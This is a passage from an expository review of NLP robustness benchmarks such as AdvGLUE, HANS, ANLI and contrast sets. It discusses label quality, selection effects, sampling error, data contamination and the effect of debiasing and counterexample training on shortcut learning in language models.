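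On adv-SST2, agreement was well below the level for ordinary sentences, even after the researchers removed every sentence on which two or more workers dissented. The edits seem to have made these sentences harder for people as well as for models. On MNLI, the filter brought agreement slightly above the level for ordinary items.

The human accuracy figures of 0.87 and 0.89 are easy to misread because they measure agreement within the group of workers who set the labels. For each item, Wang and colleagues picked one of five workers at random and compared that worker's label with the majority label of the same five. The chosen worker has an 80% chance of matching the majority when the vote is four to one and always matches when it is unanimous, so the expected score can't be below 0.8. A proper human score would need new workers who had no part in choosing the items.

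New workers would probably do a little worse. If 60% of all readers would give an edited sentence its original label, there is about a 34% chance that at least four of five workers would do so and the sentence would get through. If only 40% of readers would, the chance is still about 9%. These sentences would look settled in the data, but a new panel would disagree about their labels.

### Doubtful labels

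An example on AdvGLUE's website changes "far less funny" to "far smaller funny" in a review. The review is still labeled negative, so a prediction of "positive" counts as an error.

The label is defensible because "smaller" suggests a lesser degree, as "less" does, the comparison with the original film still sounds unfavorable, and at least four of five workers chose "negative". But "far smaller funny" isn't grammatical, so a model that fails on this item may be bad at repairing broken sentences and still be good at judging the sentiment of normal ones.

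The public item in which a film "bores fun at the democratic exercise" raises the same problem. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* lists a worse one, "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor", labeled positive. The sentence doesn't praise or criticize anything, and it reads like a paraphrase missing half of the original. ChatGPT answered "negative", which is about as reasonable as the official label.

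It's unclear how many labels are wrong or disputed. If one in ten were wrong, a perfect reader would still score 90%, so label errors at that rate couldn't alone explain scores around 60%. They matter more for strong models, because a few disputed items could make up most of their remaining errors.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) independently tested nine attacks, using output that no one had filtered by hand. They showed 378 people original and attacked texts from three sentiment datasets, including one from Rotten Tomatoes. The participants correctly labeled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the attacked texts. For the three attacks also used in AdvGLUE, they correctly labeled 85.9% of the texts from TextFooler, 71.1% from BERT-ATTACK and 63.5% from SememePSO.

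Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed people's understanding of 28% of the texts. That figure overstates the effect, because people also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the originals. The edits account for about 17 percentage points, which is still far too many for a test set, so some human filtering is necessary.

### The selection effect

Every surrogate mislabels the adv-SST2 items that passed the transfer filter. Because there are only two labels, any other model's score on these items is the share on which it disagrees with the surrogates. A model that answers at random scores about 50%. A model related to the surrogates can score much lower if it shares most of their errors, even if it classifies ordinary reviews far more accurately than chance.

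Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this effect without editing any sentences. They used an algorithm called AFLite to select hard examples from MNLI's validation set. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a partly trained model's internal representations of the examples; this model is called the adversary. It then discards the examples that most of these classifiers get right and repeats the process on the rest.

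They did this with 18 adversaries and tested 18 fully trained models on each resulting set. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full validation set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Selecting examples can therefore cut a score in half without changing any sentences.

The ranking of the models also depended on which adversary had done the filtering. When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places, and it never rose. The filter also favored examples on which MNLI's original annotators had disagreed, and more so with stronger adversaries. (AdvGLUE's four-of-five rule works against this last problem.)

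Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI. In the second and third rounds of collection, its writers tried to fool RoBERTa (Large). Most models trained on ordinary inference data scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa (Large) scored well below chance.

Wang and colleagues consider the objection that a model could top their leaderboard just by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that the transfer filter selects weaknesses that many models share, and note that ELECTRA, which wasn't a surrogate, averaged 41.7 on AdvGLUE, compared with 50.2 for RoBERTa. But this gap comes entirely from MNLI and the small inference task RTE. ELECTRA tied with RoBERTa on adv-SST2 and beat it on the other two tasks, so the reply is reasonable for inference but has little support for sentiment.

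The selection effect also explains how scores can be very low even when few attacks are valid. The curated attack success rate, which counts only the edits that passed every filter, averages about 6.5% for SST-2 and 3.8% for MNLI. If a surrogate gets 950 of 1,000 SST-2 sentences right, an average attack finds a successful edit for about 603 of those, and about 61 of these edits pass every filter.

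| How the 61 surviving edits are used | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| As a test set of their own | 0% |
| In place of their originals among the 1,000 sentences | 88.9% |

Both figures describe the same model and the same edits. The first is the model's accuracy on sentences chosen because it fails on them. The second is closer to its accuracy on film reviews in general when they are altered by one attack.

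But the curated rate can understate the share of sentences on which someone could validly fool the model, because it leaves out good edits that failed to fool the other two surrogates or changed too many words. It also covers only one attack at a time. The best single attack on SST-2 has a curated rate of 10.5%, and the rates of all eight add up to 52%. An attacker who tried all eight would therefore succeed on between 10.5% and 52% of the sentences, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same ones.

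### Sampling error

For a score p on n items, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It's largest when p is 50%:

| Test set | Items | 95% margin near a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Public adv-SST2 | 148 | ±8.1 points |
| Public adv-MNLI, matched | 121 | ±8.9 points |
| Public adv-MNLI, matched and mismatched | 283 | ±5.8 points |
| Hidden adv-SST2 | 1,420 | ±2.6 points |
| Hidden adv-MNLI | 1,864 | ±2.3 points |

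ChatGPT's score of 60.1% on the public sentiment items is compatible with a true accuracy from about 52% to 68%. It got one more sentence right than Flan-T5, which is too small a difference to show that it is more accurate.

When two models answer the same items, it's better to compare them item by item, because only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the models differ in this way on 40 of the 148 public sentences, the better model has to get at least 27 of those 40 right before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for its lead, which is then 9.5 points in accuracy.

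The formula assumes independent items, but AdvGLUE often includes several versions of one source sentence. If each sentence had three versions and a model's results on them had a correlation of 0.5, the true margin would be about 1.4 times the figure in the table. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing model scores, cites a case with repeated answers to the same items where the corrected standard error was more than three times the usual one.

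*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the usual formula at all for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. The choice of formula makes almost no difference for scores near 60%. But if a strong model got 146 of the 148 sentences right, the usual formula would give a range of 96.8% to 100.5%, and a score above 100% is impossible. The Wilson interval, a better formula, gives 95.2% to 99.6%. The choice will matter more as scores on the public part approach 100%.

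### Test items in the training data

Wang and colleagues released the public items with their labels in 2021 and the hidden part in January 2024. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, so later models may have seen some of the answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that most, and perhaps all, public test sets with fixed answers end up in commonly used training data.

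*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination, where the training data contain only the test sentences, from input-and-label contamination, where they also contain the answers. The public AdvGLUE files pose the second, more serious risk because they include a label with each sentence.

There seems to be no direct evidence that any particular model was trained on AdvGLUE, and such evidence would be hard to get for models whose developers keep their training data secret. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT might have seen all of GLUE, and raises a similar concern about any language dataset from before 2022. It therefore uses datasets released in 2022 for its tests on unfamiliar kinds of text. But AdvGLUE dates from 2021, so the paper's adversarial results carry some of the same risk.

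A model might also score higher because its training data included the original SST-2 sentences and their labels, even if it didn't include the edited versions. If the model has memorized that the sentence about "primitive force" is positive, it may recognize the version with "bybble" and give the same answer. A search of the training data for the exact edited sentence would miss this.

Contamination would normally raise scores, so it doesn't undermine the low scores of early models, but it makes a high score from a recent model hard to interpret. Results on the hidden part from before 2024, including GPT-4's, are less likely to be affected than any later result on either part.

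### The case against attack-based tests

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked which robustness tests were still worth using. They reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022, collected 101 pairs of a training set and a test set from a different source, and fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

Some of the tests had stopped being difficult. On 14 pairings, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than 3 points on the other test set. For test sets designed to be hard, the researchers looked at models with at least 85% ordinary accuracy and reported the best result on each:

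| Test set | Best accuracy | Drop from that model's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with small changes that reverse the sentiment | 95.7% | 0.3 points |
| MNLI, "hard" part of the matched set | 88.4% | 3.0 points |
| StressTest, worst category | 76.8% | 14.4 points |
| ANLI, first round | 66.0% | 26.1 points |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6% | 42.5 points |

The best model in 2018 scored 64.1% on the same "hard" part of MNLI, so there had been progress on examples whose hypothesis doesn't give away the label. Sentiment models had also become robust to the tests in the survey. But models still made many errors on ANLI and parts of StressTest, which both supply items for adv-MNLI. Larger models generally did better, though not on every test. No model scored above 95% on even half of the simple CheckList tests for spotting duplicate questions, although all had over 89% ordinary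 accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues were more critical of tests that run a new attack against each model. They examined five attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger, and found two problems. The first is that the edits often changed the right answer. On MNLI, three of the attacks did this in about 40% of examples, and a fourth did it in even more. GPT-4 judged the labels, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%. If it misjudged changed and unchanged labels at the same rate, the true rate for the 40% figure would be about 33% to 38%, which is still high.

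The second problem is that a simple defense stops many attacks. The researchers trained BERT to tell ordinary examples from ones that TextFooler had edited. On MNLI, this detector also caught 40% to 84% of the valid edits from attacks it hadn't seen in training, except one called BAE. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary examples.

They therefore propose a stricter attack success rate:

(number of inputs where the edit fools the model, keeps the label and escapes the detector) / (number of inputs the model originally classified correctly)

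A detector that flagged everything would reduce this rate to zero but make the system useless, so they also report a defense failure rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. An attacker succeeds if either rate is high.

Under the new measure, TextFooler's success rate against the model GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. This is the most favorable case for the defense, because the detector was trained on examples from TextFooler. DeepWordBug, which changes characters, had the smallest drop on MNLI, but its success rate still fell by an average of 51.5 points.

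Changed labels are a problem for any use of these tests, while a detector matters for the security of a working system, such as a spam filter. The detector does not affect whether the classifier behind it relies on shortcuts, and a person can read "mathcing programs" without one. The attacks in this experiment searched only for edits that fooled the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for edits that fool both, so the 6% may not last.

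Attacks on newer models need the same label checks. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested models that return a choice or a score instead of free text. Their attacks on one model, Jev, succeeded on 93.9% of the SST-2 sentences it had classified correctly. When they counted only edited sentences that two other language models still labelled correctly, the rate fell to 73.5%. For a second model, KEV, which received the same edits, it fell from 70.2% to 34.0%. The edits can fool the checking models too, so the lower figures may underestimate the success rates.

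A filtered and fixed set such as AdvGLUE addresses some of these complaints. People have checked the labels of the machine-made edits, and every model gets the same items, so a difference between two scores can't come from the search for edits happening to work better against one model. Lan and colleagues also built a fixed set, and they reported results for the models used to select its items separately from results for 24 other models. The lowest error rate among those 24 on the edited texts was 11.4%. The items therefore exposed weaknesses that weren't specific to the selection models, though the individual rates are imprecise because there were only 141 text edits.

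A fixed test set can overstate a model's robustness because nobody searches for edits that fool that particular model. A new model that differs a lot from BERT and RoBERTa faces an easier test on AdvGLUE than they did, so it could score well and still be easy to fool with edits made specifically for it.

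## Test sets that remove or reverse one chosen shortcut

Unlike AdvGLUE, some test sets target a suspected shortcut, using items on which it gives the wrong answer or no help. Others contain whatever items people or algorithms found to be hard for a particular model.

### Templates in which the cue misleads

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They built a test set called HANS to check this. It covers three versions of the rule, from loosest to strictest:

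| What the premise contains | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | MNLI pairs for and against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| The hypothesis as an unbroken string | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| The hypothesis as a grammatical unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

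The last column counts MNLI training pairs, and each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. The loosest rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, so training does little to make a model learn a better one. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), and a model can handle those with a second shortcut based on negation.

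For each version of the rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the hypothesis follows from the premise and five in which it doesn't. They filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, which gave 30,000 pairs. The nouns and verbs make sense in any combination, so a model can't use the plausibility of the sentences to find the answer. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment.

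BERT and three older networks got almost all the entailments right, but they mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailments, where guessing would score 50%. BERT got none of the pairs right when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 49% when the hypothesis came from an "if" clause.

People found HANS fairly hard too. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of it, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MNLI in another study. Three linguists did better on HANS, averaging 97%. The HANS crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so the overlap rule probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

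The weak point of HANS is that its sentences don't look much like MNLI's. In the conference talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022) compared HANS with high-overlap pairs taken from MNLI. On the non-entailments, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs, while RoBERTa (Large) scored 56.2% and 93.6%. According to the talk, the templates used to generate HANS introduce unfamiliar constructions along with the misleading cue, and a model may fail because of either.

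But the MNLI pairs may be too easy. If they resemble McCoy and colleagues' 261 exceptions, about half contain a negation that gives away the answer. BERT probably depends on overlap less than HANS suggests but more than the MNLI pairs suggest.

### Small edits that change the label

A template can only test a cue that somebody has thought of. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) wanted to break correlations without listing them first. They asked crowdworkers to rewrite IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the reviews coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a "thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one and put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic.

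Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one at random for each of 2,440 reviews. They then trained several classifiers on 1,707 originals, on the 1,707 revised versions, or on both. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy on original test reviews and the second is accuracy on revised ones:

| Training reviews | Word-counting classifier | LSTM | BERT |
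|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80.0 / 51.0% | 79.3 / 55.7% | 87.4 / 82.2% |
| Revised | 58.3 / 91.2% | 62.5 / 89.1% | 80.4 / 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7 / 87.3% | 81.5 / 92.0% | 88.5 / 95.1% |

The LSTM, an older network that reads text word by word, fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, and the word counter fell to chance. Both had evidently learned from words that have little to do with whether a review is positive or negative. For example, the word counter associated "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. The workers left such words unchanged, so after the edit these words all pointed to the wrong label, as in a reversed set.

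Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on reviews from which they had deleted the passages the workers changed. The LSTM still scored 60.2% on intact reviews, so the remaining text carries some information about the label. BERT scored 49.2%. In the main experiment, BERT lost only about 5 points on the revised reviews. The well-known drop from 79.3% to 55.7% was the LSTM's, and that type of model was already being replaced.

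The edits introduce new cues. A classifier that only counts words scored 91.2% when trained and tested on revised reviews, compared with 80.0% on originals. The workers probably reused a small set of words, since "great", "best" and "amazing" were among their most frequent additions when they made a review positive. BERT also distinguished revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. A model may therefore do well on the revised reviews by relying on common sentiment words.

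For inference, the researchers had workers edit SNLI pairs, changing the premise or the hypothesis but not both. Changing only the premise tests whether a model relies on cues in the hypothesis, because the hypothesis stays the same while the right answer changes. An LSTM given only the hypothesis scored 69.0% on ordinary SNLI pairs and 15.4% on pairs with an edited premise, far below the 35% from always choosing the most common label. BERT, trained on all of SNLI and given both sentences, fell from 90.4% to 54.3% between the same two sets.

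A year before *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the people who know a dataset best should edit its test items. They list the abilities the dataset is meant to test, then make small edits that call on those abilities and usually change the correct label. They don't look at a model's responses while editing, so the edits don't target one model's weaknesses. The edited versions of one item form its contrast set. A model is "consistent" on an item only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.

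BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on ordinary IMDb test reviews to 84.2% on edited ones. The test used 488 reviews, each with one edited version. The researchers also tested themselves on a sample of reviews that others had edited. They scored 94.3% on the ordinary versions and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits don't seem to have made the reviews harder for people.

BERT was consistent on 77.8% of the reviews. If the 488 originals were about as easy as the rest of the test set, BERT got both versions wrong on almost none of the reviews, so it must have given both versions the same label on nearly all of the other 22%. Scores fell further on some other tasks. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, a specialized model's score dropped from 79.9 to 54.2.

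Contrast sets take skilled work, usually one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets, like any complementary set, can reveal a problem but can't prove there is none.

### Mirrored examples that balance a cue

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a task where they could cancel a whole class of cues at once. Each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two statements called warrants. The model must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google", and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

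BERT's best run scored 77%, only about three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task seems to need knowledge about the world that the model had not been given. They looked for words that predicted the correct answer, and the strongest was "not". In 64% of items, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. Choosing the warrant with "not" in those items and guessing on the rest would score about 57%.

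That can't account for 77%, and the warrant with "not" was right in only 52% of the test items. Better evidence is that BERT reached 71% in its best run when it saw only the warrants, without the claim or the reason. It must have found other patterns in them as well.

Niven and Kao cancelled these patterns with a new test set that contains each item twice, once with the original claim and once with the claim negated. The wrong warrant always supports the opposite claim, so it becomes the right one when the claim is negated. For example, if the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right choice becomes the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google. A rule based only on the warrants makes the same choice both times, so it is right once per pair and scores exactly 50%. This holds for any pattern in the warrants, including ones nobody has noticed.

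BERT, trained on the original kind of items, scored 53% at best on this set and 50% on average. The method is limited because it balances only cues within the warrants. When the researchers also trained BERT on items with negated claims, its score rose above chance again, which they attribute to word patterns that span the claim and the warrant. The method also needs a task with this kind of symmetry. Negating one sentence in an MNLI pair cannot reliably make a wrong answer right, because a neutral pair usually stays neutral.

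### Examples written or filtered to defeat a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) built ANLI by having people search for examples that fool a model, a search that AdvGLUE mostly leaves to programs. A crowdworker received a short passage as the premise and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the worker could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds. At least two other people then checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model.

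After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the data they had collected, and the workers then tried to fool that model. The target was BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third. The share of hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third.

RoBERTa (Large), trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% on the test sets of ANLI's three rounds. Adding ANLI's training data and another dataset raised its scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. But a version trained on the same data with only the hypotheses as input scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so including the premises improved the third-round score by less than two points.

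Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the later rounds are. They rule out poor training data as the cause because a model trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MNLI. Guessing would score 33%, so the same figures also show that ANLI's hypotheses still give some answers away, through the habits of the people who wrote them to fool a model.

The main difficulty with ANLI is that it doesn't target any one shortcut. On average, 58% of the examples that an expert analyzed needed outside knowledge or reasoning from additional facts, and 27% involved numbers. A model can fail on them because it doesn't know something, even if it uses no shortcut. The selection effect that Phang and colleagues found also applies to ANLI, because its examples target BERT and RoBERTa.

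AFLite, the filter that Phang and colleagues used, needs no writers. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used RoBERTa as the adversary, after training it on a tenth of the data that they then set aside. They scored each remaining example i by how often simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data without i, labeled it correctly:

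p(i) = (correct predictions for i when it was held out) / (all predictions for i when it was held out)

The filtering stopped when the dataset reached a chosen size or no example scored above a chosen threshold. An example that 60 of 64 classifiers label correctly has a score of 0.94, so the filter would probably remove it early.

After filtering, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% on SNLI and from 90.3% to 66.2% on MNLI. The filtered SNLI training set was much smaller than the original, but its size explains little of the drop, because the model still scored 88.3% when trained on a random selection of the same size. The accuracy of a RoBERTa given only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter removed many clues in the hypotheses that reveal the label.

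However, human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. A high score means only that a simple classifier can predict the label, either because the example contains a giveaway or because it is easy without one. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove both kinds of example.

Adv-MNLI's added statements and number problems come from the stress tests for MNLI that Naik and colleagues published in 2018. The stress tests also cover antonyms. RoBERTa, trained on ANLI and other inference data, scored 85.9% on antonyms and 80.6% on numbers, compared with 14.4% and 28.8% for an older model. Its lead was much smaller on pairs with added statements, where it scored 62.2% if the statement added a negation and 67.4% if it diluted word overlap.

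The added statements may not work by disturbing the cues they target. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) built a classifier from features such as word overlap, negation and length. It got every HANS non-entailment wrong, as expected, but did not do much worse on the stress tests than on ordinary MNLI pairs. They suggest that the added statements may affect models in other ways, perhaps just by being odd.

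### Large language models on HANS and ANLI

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six open models on five inference benchmarks, including HANS and the third round of ANLI. Three were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three were made by Mistral. All were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers listed the possible answers by letter and took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability.

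Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on both test sets. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. On ANLI, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none of the six exceeded 70%.

Disputed labels can't explain most of the remaining ANLI errors, because the expert who analyzed the examples for Nie and colleagues questioned only 3% to 4% of them. On MNLI, by contrast, Madaan and colleagues looked at 40 pairs that the largest Llama model got wrong and found some room for interpretation in every one. Earlier researchers had collected 100 human labels per pair for part of MNLI, and the majority label differed from the official one on 32% of these pairs. Scoring by the majority label instead raised the model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%.

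A single accuracy figure for HANS can hide whether a model relies on the overlap rule, which the test set was built to detect. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, and so does one that guesses at random. A model that scores 80% might get all the entailments and 60% of the non-entailments right, which would be clear evidence of the overlap rule, or it might get 80% of each right, which would not.

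Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the test items might have appeared in the models' training data. They trained two Llama-style models, searched the training text for overlaps with the benchmarks, and found that these overlaps had practically no effect on the scores. Their results come from 2024 base models that had to answer without reasoning first, so the results are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

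### Ignoring what doesn't matter and noticing what does

AdvGLUE and contrast sets both change a small part of an existing item, but they test for opposite responses. AdvGLUE's edits leave the correct label unchanged, so a model that labeled the original correctly passes if it gives the same label again. Contrast sets use edits that change the correct label, so the model passes only if it switches to the new one.

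The sentence about *Roger Dodger* shows how a model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a keyword model follows the earlier rule and answers "positive" whenever it finds "compelling". A second, distractible model understands how "most" and "least" affect the words after them, but it has never seen a web address in a review and treats one as a sign of a negative review.

| Version of the sentence | Right label | Keyword model | Distractible model |
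|---|---|---|---|
| "Roger Dodger is one of the most compelling variations on this theme" | positive | positive | positive |
| The same with a random web address at the end | positive | positive | negative |
| The same with "least" in place of "most" | negative | positive | negative |

The keyword model scores better on the label-preserving test, although it uses little of the sentence beyond the keyword. The label-changing test reverses the ranking. AdvGLUE would also include typos and synonyms for "compelling", which might well make the keyword model fail. But these edits keep the sentence positive, so they can't show that the model would ignore the word "least".

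Label-changing edits have the opposite weakness. Both versions of a contrast pair are normally well-formed English, so a model can be consistent on every pair and still fail when a sentence contains a single typo. The hand-written items in adv-SST2 about negation and the order of events test some of the same things as contrast sets, but they make up only 11% of adv-SST2, and most have no original to compare with.

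BERT scored 82.2% on Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews, and a larger BERT scored 33.0% on adv-SST2. The edits in the two sets were selected too differently for these scores to show whether BERT is better at noticing important changes than at ignoring unimportant ones. Wang and colleagues chose most of their edits because they had fooled three models, while Kaushik and colleagues collected theirs without using any model. A fair comparison would need label-preserving and label-changing edits of the same sentences, both chosen without regard to what a model gets wrong.

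### What training on counterexamples does

If a model learns a shortcut because the training data support it, one remedy is to add examples that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built on the HANS templates to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. Most of their models then did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

The models might have just learned the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT did well on some of the omitted templates. But when the added pairs included passive sentences only as non-entailments, it got every passive entailment wrong. It had apparently replaced the old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means no entailment.

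Models can also learn from the few counterexamples that a dataset already has. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues counted 727 MNLI training examples, about 0.2% of the total, that are non-entailments whose hypotheses use only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably by a stricter definition. With longer fine-tuning than usual, BERT reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in McCoy and colleagues' experiments, and RoBERTa (Large) reached 77.1%. BERT without pretraining stayed at 49.9%.

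Tu and colleagues tested whether the counterexamples were responsible by removing non-entailments from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not have this effect. Pretraining seems to help a model learn from rare exceptions, but the training data still has to contain them.

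This also explains why the longer fine-tuning helped. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Most researchers stop training when validation accuracy levels off, which is before the model has learned the exceptions.

He, Zha and Wang left the data alone and changed the training objective. Their method, residual fitting, begins with a deliberately crude classifier that sees only the suspected cues, such as word overlap. They then train the main model in combination with it:

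p(y | x) ∝ p_crude(y | cues) × p_main(y | x)

The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1 over the three labels. During this stage, the researchers train only the main model and keep the crude classifier fixed. They then discard the crude classifier and use the main model alone.

Suppose the main model starts by giving each label a probability of 1/3. In ordinary training, the loss on every example is −ln(1/3), or about 1.10. When the two models' predictions are combined, the loss is only 0.11 if the crude classifier already gives the right label a probability of 0.9, so the example changes the main model little. The loss is 3.00 if the cues point to a wrong label and the crude classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.05. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cues are misleading.

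With a crude classifier based on overlap, negation and length, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, but its F1 score on the HANS non-entailments rose to an average of 57.7. (F1 combines the share of non-entailments that the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts one, and has a maximum of 100.) The gain was either 21 or 51 points, because the starting score was 36.4 according to He's 2022 talk, but the figures in the original paper average 6.7.

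The protection was also narrow. The same debiased model did slightly worse than ordinary BERT on entailments in the stress test that dilutes word overlap, with an F1 of 15.0 compared with 19.2. The method depends on a good guess about the cue. When the crude classifier was given only the hypothesis, and so could not use overlap, the average on HANS was 48.1.

AFLite doesn't require guessing the shortcut in advance. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI that remained after a milder version of the filter. They tested it on HANS examples in which the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise but isn't entailed by it. Accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random third.

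Training on people's label-changing edits has had mixed results, but it helped with sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT trained on originals plus revisions with BERT trained on the same total number of examples, all originals. The edited data raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

For natural language inference, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that models trained on edited examples generalize no better than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. In some cases, the edited data made models less robust to challenging examples. Editing an example probably takes workers about as long as writing a new one, so the paper concludes that there is no obvious reason to collect edits for training,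 though it still recommends them for testing.

One likely cause is that editors have habits, as did the people who wrote the original hypotheses. He's talk presents an analysis, done with Joshi, of the SNLI edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected. Contradictions made up 52% of the original examples with a negation word and 66% of the edited ones. For pairs with more than 90% word overlap, the share of entailments rose from 66% to 77%. The edits had strengthened two of the best-known cues in the dataset. Adding "not" is the quickest way to turn a pair into a contradiction, so many editors presumably did that.

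The talk illustrates a related problem with four short reviews. "The book is good" becomes "The book is not good", and "The movie is boring" becomes "The movie is fascinating". After these edits, a simple classifier no longer associates "book" with praise, as intended. But "good" now occurs once with each label, so the classifier stops using it too. Editors change only one of the many features they could, and the model may learn to rely on that feature alone. In Joshi and He's experiments, training on more varied types of edits improved accuracy on MNLI, even with the same number of examples.

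Balancing a cue exactly across labels may not be enough to stop a model from relying on it. In another experiment from the talk, the researchers trained RoBERTa on a selection of MNLI pairs in which high overlap was equally common with every label, so overlap alone did not predict the label. The model's accuracy still changed when they tested it on pairs with low overlap. The talk distinguishes cues that are irrelevant to the label, such as the name of a film, from cues that are part of the meaning, such as negation and overlap. Once the data are balanced, a model can learn to ignore a film's name, but it still has to use "not". The effect of "not" on the label depends on the rest of the sentence, so the model needs examples of many different sentences to learn it.

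## What a score can show about understanding

Researchers draw conclusions about understanding from low scores and from high ones. The inference from failure has two premises:

1. Whoever understands a sentence answers its harmless variants correctly.
2. The model answers them wrongly.

The conclusion is that the model doesn't understand the sentence. The inference from success also has two premises:

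1. A model without understanding would fail the test.
2. The model passes it.

Here the conclusion is that the model understands. Both inferences are logically valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject a premise.

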